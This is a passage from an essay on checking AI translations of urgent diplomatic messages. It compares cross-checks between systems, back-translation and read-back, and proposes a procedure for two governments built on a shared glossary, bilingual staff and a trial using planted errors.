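A recipient who has the source text can translate it with two systems from different developers and compare the results in their own language. If one version has "2 miles" and the other has "12 miles", at least one is wrong. The recipient can't tell which, but knows to ask before acting.

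The value of this method depends almost entirely on whether the systems make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 2% of messages wrong. If their errors are independent, both fail on

$$0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004$$

or 0.04% of messages, which is four in 10,000. Even in those four, they will probably make different mistakes, and the recipient may still notice. But if half of each system's errors are ones that the other system makes too, both fail on about 1% of messages, or 100 in 10,000. That is 25 times as many, and the two versions are likely to agree on the wrong meaning, which would make the recipient more confident in it.

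Different systems probably share some errors, because developers train their models on much of the same text and two products with different names may use the same underlying model. Google Translate, Gemini and GPT-5.6 all got the gender of the same Czech nurses wrong, and most systems resolved the ambiguous oracle in the same way. Two systems would also tend to choose the same common name for a disputed island.

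*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compared two automatic checks on English translations from Pali, the ancient language of many Buddhist scriptures. The 600 translations that back-translation flagged as most suspicious, out of 3,000, contained 67% of the major errors, so the check missed about a third. Back-translation took more computing than a simpler score based partly on comparison with other translations, but didn't clearly outperform it.

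Two checks that catch similar numbers of errors can still catch different ones, so a government choosing a pair would have to compare which errors each check misses, not just how many. Pali is hardly typical of diplomatic communication, and the Pali sample deliberately included many risky translations. Even so, fewer than a quarter of the translations that back-translation flagged had major errors.

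Asking the same model several times is a weaker form of comparison, because it can remove occasional mistakes but not those the model makes every time. Chopra and colleagues ran each error-detecting model three times and combined the results by vote. Voting helped a few models considerably, changed little for most, and made the results slightly worse for some.

Two correct translations also rarely use the same words. A recipient who can't read the original has to partly guess whether "demands" and "insists on" differ in a way that matters. A third model could list the differences between the two translations, but comparing them won't reveal an error that both contain.

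### Read-back

In a read-back, the recipient restates the message, and the sender reads a translation of the restatement. Pilots similarly repeat an air traffic controller's instruction. Physicians ask patients to explain instructions in their own words, a method called teach-back, which AskQE cites as a human parallel to its questions.

In the invented crisis near Port Velin, the ship's command answered, "Understood. The ship will stay outside the limit." The reply left out the distance, so it hid the error. A proper read-back would have been "You may fire if our ship comes within 2 miles of Port Velin." The sender would have seen the wrong number and could have corrected it before the ship crossed the 12-mile line.

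Read-back tests what the recipient understood, rather than what the translation says as back-translation does. This means it can catch problems that occur after translation, such as a summary that leaves out a condition or an officer who reads "may" as "will". The recipient can also start a read-back without waiting for the sender to become suspicious.

Read-back relies on translation too, so the return translation can hide some errors by reversing them. A Chinese official would write "Diaoyu" when reading the message back, and the Japanese sender might still see "Senkaku". The return translation can also introduce an error. If 2% of return translations are wrong, the sender will see a false mismatch in about one read-back in 50, and each side may briefly suspect the other of distorting its words.

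An adversary may also have reasons not to cooperate. A navy that restates a threat might seem to accept it, so both sides need to agree beforehand that a read-back confirms only the meaning of a message. A dishonest recipient could restate the message correctly and later claim to have misunderstood it, although the record would make that harder. If a message contains a deliberately ambiguous phrase, asking one side how it understood the phrase could restart the argument the ambiguity was meant to postpone.

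### A procedure for two governments

None of these methods is good enough alone, but their weaknesses differ somewhat, so two governments that wanted to use AI translation for urgent messages could combine them.

The two governments would start by making the source text the only authoritative version. The sender would sign it digitally and send it in the original language, and both governments would keep a copy, so anyone who later checked a translation would start from the right text. Translations would be working copies, and neither government could hold the other to a translation's wording.

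Each government would then translate incoming messages with its own system, much as each side translates what it receives on the Moscow–Washington hotline, so no shared intermediary would control both sides' messages. The recipient would also run a second system from another developer. Before sending, the sender would check the message with a back-translation and a question table, preferably using a system that hadn't been trained on the ministry's own documents. If a phrase translated badly, the sender could rewrite it, which is often easier than repairing the translation.

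The governments would agree in advance on a glossary, a list of paired terms with fixed meanings. It should cover place names, military units, degrees of concern, and words such as "may", "will" and "must". For disputed places, it could list both names and require translations to keep the one the sender used. It could also include an agreed translation for a deliberately ambiguous phrase, if negotiators had found one. A simple program could check that each listed term in the source text has its paired term in the translation. Because the program would compare words with a fixed list, it wouldn't tend to make the same mistakes as a language model. It would need to recognise different word endings in languages such as Russian, and it could still give wrong results when a word like "strike" has more than one meaning.

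For messages about military movements, the recipient would read back the places, numbers, deadlines and conditions, along with what the sender said it may or will do. Most of the automatic checks take seconds, but the read-back might take a few minutes because one person has to write it and another has to read it.

Both governments would also keep bilingual people on call and decide beforehand when to involve them. Leaving that decision to an official at the time would be risky, because the errors that most need a bilingual reader often look fine. The governments might involve them for any message that threatens force, any promise that binds a government, any mismatch that a read-back doesn't resolve, and any decision that would be hard to reverse, such as opening fire. For language pairs where AI translation tests badly, a bilingual person would read every message. Each government would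 need its own people, for the same reason that each leader normally brings an interpreter.

The evidence for the parts of this procedure is uneven:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Back-translation by the sender | Tested with physicians and with members of the public, on health texts |
| Question table | Tested with members of the public, on planted errors in Spanish |
| Automatic error detection | Tested on collections of sentences, with much weaker results for subtle errors |
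| Comparing numbers and units | Tested on planted errors in machinery manuals |
| Signed source text, translated by the recipient | Long use of a similar arrangement on the hotline, but with human translators |
| Second system for the recipient | Indirect evidence from Pali, where a score based partly on comparing translations did about as well as back-translation |
| Glossary and read-back | Not part of any of the experiments described here |
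| Bilingual people for stated cases | A sound principle, but these experiments didn't test when to call them |

None of these experiments tested the whole combination or used diplomatic messages. A trial wouldn't be very expensive. Two groups of officials with no common language could exchange messages about an invented crisis, using the full procedure for some messages and AI translation alone for others. Bilingual researchers would plant errors in the translations and record how many went unnoticed, how long the checks took and how often a correct message was held up.

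The planted errors should include many of the kinds that several methods miss, such as a changed place name or a "may" that becomes "will". If the officials caught all 300 out of 300 such errors, researchers could be 95% confident that they miss less than about 1% of errors like these. Researchers should also leave in some of the systems' own mistakes, since detectors have done much better on planted errors than on subtle real ones.
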